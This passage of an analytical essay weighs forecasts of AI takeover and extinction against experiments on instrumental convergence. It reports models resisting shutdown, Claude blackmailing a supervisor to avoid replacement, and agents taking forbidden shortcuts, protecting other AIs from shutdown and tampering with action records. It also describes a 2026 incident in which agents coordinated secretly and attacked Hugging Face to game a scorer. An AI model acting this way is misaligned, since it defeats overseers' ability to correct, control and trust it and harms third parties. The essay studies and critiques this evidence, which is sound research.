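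His figure for industrial expansion comes mostly from a judgement about kindness and trade. He thinks there is an 85% chance that a system would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough. That gives 0.85 × 0.8, or about a 70% chance that a small motive saves most people. He then makes the forecast slightly more hopeful, because some systems might care more strongly or not want rapid industrial growth. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so the separate figures are more useful as a guide to his reasoning than as precise estimates.

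Yudkowsky and Soares are far more pessimistic. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, Soares says that building superhuman AI anytime soon with methods like today's would be "a death sentence". His claim covers both the chance of a takeover and what would follow, while Greenblatt's estimates assume a takeover has happened. If a takeover had a 40% chance, Greenblatt's 25% would mean a 10% chance of extinction by this route. Soares allows that humans might survive in some odd way, such as on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, and says he isn't arguing against this with high confidence.

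Svarc doubts an earlier step in the argument. Nation-states have long-term goals, favour some people over others and often come into conflict, but we don't conclude that a very powerful state would destroy humanity. He asks for a concrete mechanism that leads from conflict to destruction. Like Thorstad, he points out that many agents could find power useful without seeking a catastrophic amount of it. Svarc argues that anyone predicting destruction must show that, for a wide range of plausible goals, a system's best chance of getting what it wants overall is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity.

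The comparison with states is weaker than it looks, because states need their own people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and rivals restrain them. Where one society was much stronger and wanted another's land more than its labour, as in much of the European settlement of the Americas, the weaker side often fared terribly. But Svarc is right that those who predict destruction have to provide the evidence. His argument shows that neither conflict nor the usefulness of power is enough to establish that a superintelligence would destroy humans, though it doesn't show that destruction is unlikely.

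These forecasts differ mainly in *k*, the weight a system would give to living humans. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to be zero, or expect the system to care about something other than the humans who now exist. Greenblatt thinks *k* will probably be large enough for the system to give up a tiny share of its resources for humans after a takeover, but often too small to prevent one. Svarc thinks a system might care enough about deferring to people, avoiding violence or following fair procedures that it wouldn't seek catastrophic power at all. Calculating how much energy a system would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight can't settle this disagreement, because the result doesn't show how much the system would be willing to give up.

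The pi-computing system does not value human survival, so once it was secure it would have no reason to leave Earth's material alone. The system that wants a high score has much less use for that material, but it might treat anyone who could change the reading as a threat. Only the instruction-following system has a built-in reason to keep people, because it needs users. However, it might prefer users whose instructions were easy to carry out.

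## Checking the forecast against existing AI systems

Because instrumental convergence is a claim about agents in general, researchers can partly test it on existing AI systems. Language models already run programs, send emails and work on some tasks for days, so some of them have chances to avoid shutdown, gain resources or escape supervision.

A frightening act is not always evidence for the theory, though. A model that refuses to shut down might be obeying a badly worded instruction or imitating a robot from a film. Behaviour supports the theory most strongly if it meets four conditions:

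- It helps the system achieve something else, and stops when it no longer helps.
- It appears in systems that are pursuing different goals.
- Nobody instructed the system to do it, and the system isn't copying a familiar character or story.
- It becomes more common as systems become more capable.

Behaviour that fails one of these tests can still be dangerous, but it supports a different forecast. For example, if a model resists shutdown because it has read about rogue robots, a system trained on other stories might not resist.

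### Resisting shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of attempts.

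Resisting shutdown was useful, because a model that shuts down can't finish the problems. But the researchers had asked the models to finish them, and had given no sign that shutdown mattered more. When they added an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% once the instruction took priority over all others.

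Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a very different figure for Grok 4, a rise from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. The two accounts may describe different versions of the test, since Palisade varied the instruction's wording and its place in the prompt. Palisade's researchers suggested survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions as possible causes, but thought these couldn't be the whole explanation.

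An interpretability team at Google DeepMind built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team's paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, uses a stricter standard than Palisade's and counts the model as complying only if its next action was to request the task that would trigger the shutdown.

| What the model had to go on | Runs in which it complied |
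|---|---|
| The maths tasks, then a shutdown message | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice that it must allow shutdown | 84% |
| A clear statement that shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| A shutdown message only after it has finished the tasks | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, over 500 runs, in the last three versions. If a model resists with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 independent runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so Gemini's true rate of resistance in the clear versions was probably below 0.3%.

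These results count against the idea that the models value survival for its own sake, because such a model should resist most when it is about to be wiped. They are less decisive about whether the models value survival as a means to other goals. In the comments on the post, a critic argued that the models had reasoned exactly as the theory predicts, because they tried to prevent a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. A clear instruction outweighed this reasoning, but that does not show the reasoning was absent. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) similarly attributes such behaviour to pursuing a goal with tools and an awareness of the situation, rather than to a survival instinct.

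A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that resisting shutdown because of one task differs from a general tendency, acquired in training, to preserve oneself whenever possible. He thinks the first explains all the results. The critic answered that the general tendency is just the same reasoning applied to more tasks.

The critic seems right about the theory, which never required a survival drive. But every run involved the same kind of task, so the experiment can't show that the behaviour would appear with other goals. Gemini may also have treated the situation as a puzzle. In the version with advance notice, 89% of the runs where it failed to comply included reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge.

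### Blackmail and the lessons of ape language

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In similar tests, also set in invented companies, models leaked information. They sometimes resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement, even without a conflict over the company's goals, and explicit warnings did not reliably prevent this.

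*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compares this kind of work to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe seemed to invent the phrase "water bird" when she saw a swan, and many people found such stories convincing. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and discovered that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

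Summerfield and colleagues argue that studies of AI "scheming" rely too much on anecdotes, often lack hypotheses and control conditions, have unclear theories and exaggerate their results. For example, people often repeat the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind, but they rarely add that a researcher had suggested the site and did the browsing for the model.

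The blackmail researchers acknowledged that their scenario blocked other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that the scenario shows what a model can do but gives little evidence of how often it would do so elsewhere. They compare a language model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster is no evidence of how he behaves offstage.

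One suggested control for shutdown experiments is an innocuous test that asks a model to recommend one dessert while also telling it that another is better. If the model wavers between desserts as often as it wavers between finishing a task and shutting down, the shutdown result may be due to conflicting instructions and have nothing to do with survival.

One reply is that some of the criticised researchers claimed only that the behaviour was possible, which a single case can prove. The comparison with actors is also less reassuring when the model has real tools, because a blackmail message does the same damage whether or not its sender is playing a part. But a forecaster still needs to know which explanation is right, because it determines whether the model's behaviour depends on the script or on what is useful for its goals.

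*Survive at All Costs* (2026) links models' misbehaviour under threat to a "personality-like" tendency towards self-preservation, measured from activity inside the network. If a model acquired this tendency from human writing, its behaviour would be weak evidence that agents with quite different origins would also protect themselves.

### A test with better controls

The most useful reply to the criticism is a better experiment. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven realistic office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a cloud service was about to run short of money. The official procedure was to cut its costs and ask for an extension, while the shortcut was to take credits from another team without approval.

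The researchers ran each task in eight versions, three times per model, for a total of 7 × 8 × 10 × 3 = 1,680 runs. A program checked what had changed on the computer, so the main result did not depend on anyone's interpretation of the model's reasoning. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%.

| Version | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route open | 4 |
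| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical and existential stakes | 3 |
| Vague rules | 14 |
| Rules permit the shortcut, which is useful | 17 |
| Rules permit the shortcut, which is useless | 1 |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route blocked | 37 |

The best evidence here for instrumental reasoning is that the models took the useful shortcut 17 times and the useless one only once, although the rules allowed both. Blocking the official route made the shortcut about nine times as common, but dramatic language about the stakes made almost no difference.

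In 83 of the 86 cases, the records suggested that the model took the shortcut to complete its task, and in 74 of these it had tried the official route first. When the money ran short and the official route was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and said the finance department could sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

The overall rate of 5.1% combines very different situations. In 18 of the 86 cases, the rules allowed the shortcut. If we count only the four versions in which the rules clearly forbade it and the official route was open, the rate is 17 in 840, or 2%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. This difference between models is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more capable models behave worse.

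In every task the model was trying to finish a job for a user, so the experiment varied the tasks more than the final goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, they blocked the official route again, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding the models of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report the problem.

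### Protecting other models

In April, Fortune (2026) reported on experiments by researchers in Berkeley and Santa Cruz, who gave models the chance to save another AI system from shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of friendly interaction with the other system. A Google DeepMind team had found in other tests that scheming almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. Dawn Song, one of the Berkeley researchers, told Fortune that her team's prompts did not stress it either.

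Her answer deals with one objection, but protecting another system doesn't obviously help a model finish its own task. The model might expect help in return, or it might be imitating human loyalty, which would explain why the friendly history matters. Researchers could test these explanations by varying how friendly the other system had been separately from how useful it would be. If the model's motive is purely instrumental, it should protect the other system only when that system is useful, regardless of their history.

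Loyalty among AI systems would still matter to a forecaster, because systems that protect one another, whatever their reason, are harder to shut down one at a time, and people could not rely on one to report another.

### What reinforcement learning does to one model

Training that rewards results seems the most likely kind to produce instrumental behaviour. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues asked whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks on subjects such as evading shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another model checks the answers for instrumental reasoning.

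*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 stages of its training. Comparing different finished models can mislead, because they usually differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning. After the model had learned to imitate example answers, 25% of its responses counted as instrumental. The share rose to 38% after training on preferences between answers, peaked at 46% early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, and then fell to 12% by the end. In a larger version of the model, the share fell from 36% before preference training to 22% at the end of reinforcement learning.

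The decline is probably real on this benchmark. The judge's verdict changed on 16 tasks between the first stage and the last, and 13 of those changes were from instrumental to not instrumental. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. The researchers' significance test results differ slightly between their abstract and main text, but all are below the usual 5% threshold.

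The height of the peak is much less certain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at that stage, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers also limited each response to 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words. If later versions of the model reasoned at greater length, the judge may have seen less of what they would have answered.

Alparslan and colleagues give a reason to doubt that every kind of reinforcement learning steadily increases instrumental behaviour. But money, access or a longer life would do little to help a model solve a maths problem. Training on long tasks with real tools may have a different effect, because those advantages would often help the model succeed.

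### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness. The company had reduced its usual safeguards for the test and meant to isolate the agents from one another. But many of them communicated, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

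Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share found the board. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on it as the attack gathered pace quickly took part.

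Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automatic scorer worked. Many had already obtained the secret code that served as the answer to their task, but believed the scorer would reject it because they hadn't used the specified weakness. The agents were first thought to be trying to steal answers. A July article in Fortune (2026) described them as looking through Hugging Face's data for solutions that would let them pass the test.

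OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains why the agents were wrong. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained the code, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of the activity. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

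The incident is strong evidence that agents can pursue access and information as means to a further goal. Some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting credentials and other things that might help the group. Under their instructions, they could use only the specified weakness, and many recognised that their actions were not allowed. Their tasks varied widely, but nearly all of them were trying to satisfy the same scorer, so we can learn little from the incident about agents with other final goals.

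The behaviour came partly from training, not only from fresh reasoning about what would help. OpenAI found that attempts to probe test systems had become more common during an earlier training run, and that training had reinforced them. It had also taught models to collaborate in some settings, and it believes they were generalising from this when they began communicating without authorisation. Agents on the message board then received requests from other agents, which they may have treated as instructions.

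Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of success but could produce information for the others, so the agents did not show a simple instinct for self-preservation. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little of their computing budget left and persuaded them to take these risks. This fits Bostrom's suggestion that software with many copies need not care much about any one of them. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in tampering with records of their actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to deceive the scorer rather than people.

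Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the records, although some of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. They had no access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents. They also did not investigate whether the agents would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances.

The incident suggests another problem with low rates in tests of single agents. If each of 10,000 independent agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way around its restrictions, the chance that at least one succeeds is

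1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

If the most persistent agent can tell the others what it discovers, they may soon all know it. A forecaster therefore needs to consider that agent and how well agents can communicate, as well as how the average agent behaves.

### From existing systems to a superintelligence

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025. They checked whether each study measured what it claimed to, measured all of it, and would apply outside the experiment. They rated the evidence for loss of control, and for self-preservation in particular, as "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability.

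None of the studies did well at showing that their results would apply to real use. For the most dangerous behaviours this may be unavoidable, because nobody could responsibly release a system to see if it would escape. Uuk and colleagues add that weak evidence about present systems does not rule out any behaviour in stronger ones. They chose studies partly for their influence, so their sample probably includes too many striking results. Even so, it did not support a firmer conclusion.

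The Hugging Face incident postdates the systems they reviewed. It addresses part of their complaint, because the agents attacked a real company and nobody had staged the opportunity. However, it does not show how agents would behave if success endangered humanity. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* makes the same point about shutdown experiments. Even if future models resist shutdown in some situations, we would need further evidence that they would do so when continuing would cause a catastrophe, since a catastrophe would also set back many final goals.

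If weaker systems don't show a behaviour, that doesn't mean they have no reason for it. To avoid shutdown, an agent might have to notice the threat, see why it matters, find a way to prevent it and carry out the plan. If it has a 50% chance of managing each step, it succeeds about 6% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 66% of the time, even though it is no more inclined to avoid shutdown than before.

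The example also shows that a rising rate doesn't prove systems are becoming more inclined to seek power, because their inclination may have stayed the same while their skill improved. A falling rate is just as hard to interpret, since training might have changed the systems' goals, taught them to follow a rule or made them better at recognising tests.

*Institutional AI* (2026) mentions a systematic review that found no clear case of full, intentional power-seeking in existing systems, and suggests that these systems are probably not sophisticated enough for it yet. That may be right, but a forecaster who counts every case of power-seeking as confirmation and explains away every absence could never find out that her theory was wrong. She should decide beforehand how likely each result would be if the theory were true and if it were false.

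Suppose a forecaster assigns a 50% chance to the theory that a superintelligence would seek power. She expects a weak system to show clear signs of power-seeking with probability 10% if the theory is true and 2% if it is false. Seeing the signs would raise her estimate from 50% to 83%, while not seeing them would lower it only to 48%. For a highly capable system with many good opportunities to seek power, she might expect signs with probability 90% if the theory is true and 20% if it is false. Not seeing them would then lower her estimate from 50% to 11%.

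Models have become better at finding indirect ways to complete a task, and earlier systems could not have carried out the attack on Hugging Face. It seems safe to expect a superintelligence to be better still. Whether it would use forbidden means is harder to predict from present trends, because models of similar ability already differ so much in whether they do. The difference between the Gemini models and GPT-5.5 is probably due more to their training than to their intelligence.

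### Results that should change the forecast

The largest gap in the evidence concerns whether agents with different final goals seek the same means. Researchers could test this by training otherwise similar models to pursue different harmless goals, then giving them long tasks and real opportunities to seek those means. If the models sought the same means, and stopped when those means became useless, confidence in instrumental convergence should rise considerably. It should rise further if they sought them despite clear prohibitions.

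Better investigations of incidents would also help. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce what they did and search the training data for similar events. It also suggests removing parts of the data and retraining to see what changes. If a model still resisted shutdown after its developers had removed rewards for cheating and stories about rogue machines from its training, habit and imitation would be much less convincing explanations.

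A less dramatic approach is to look for contradictions in a model's judgements, as in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). For example, researchers could ask a model whether a company should replace an old system with a better one, then ask again with the model itself as the old system. A system whose only goal was to get the work done should give the same answer both times. If it objected only to its own replacement, self-preservation would seem to be a goal in its own right, which is a different reason for concern.

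Confidence in the forecast should fall if highly capable agents repeatedly give up useful but forbidden means in realistic conditions, especially when they have no sign that anyone is watching. The tests would have to be much larger than the present ones. GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 runs, but if we treat the runs as independent, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8% at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence level that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million runs without a single shortcut.

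Of the three candidate goals, keeping a measured score at its maximum most closely matches these results, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to satisfy a scorer. For the instruction-following system, the experiments suggest that clear priorities and an honest way to report failure would make a large difference. No experiment gave a model an unlimited goal like computing digits of pi and the freedom to pursue it for years, so the forecast for a system with that goal still depends almost entirely on theory.
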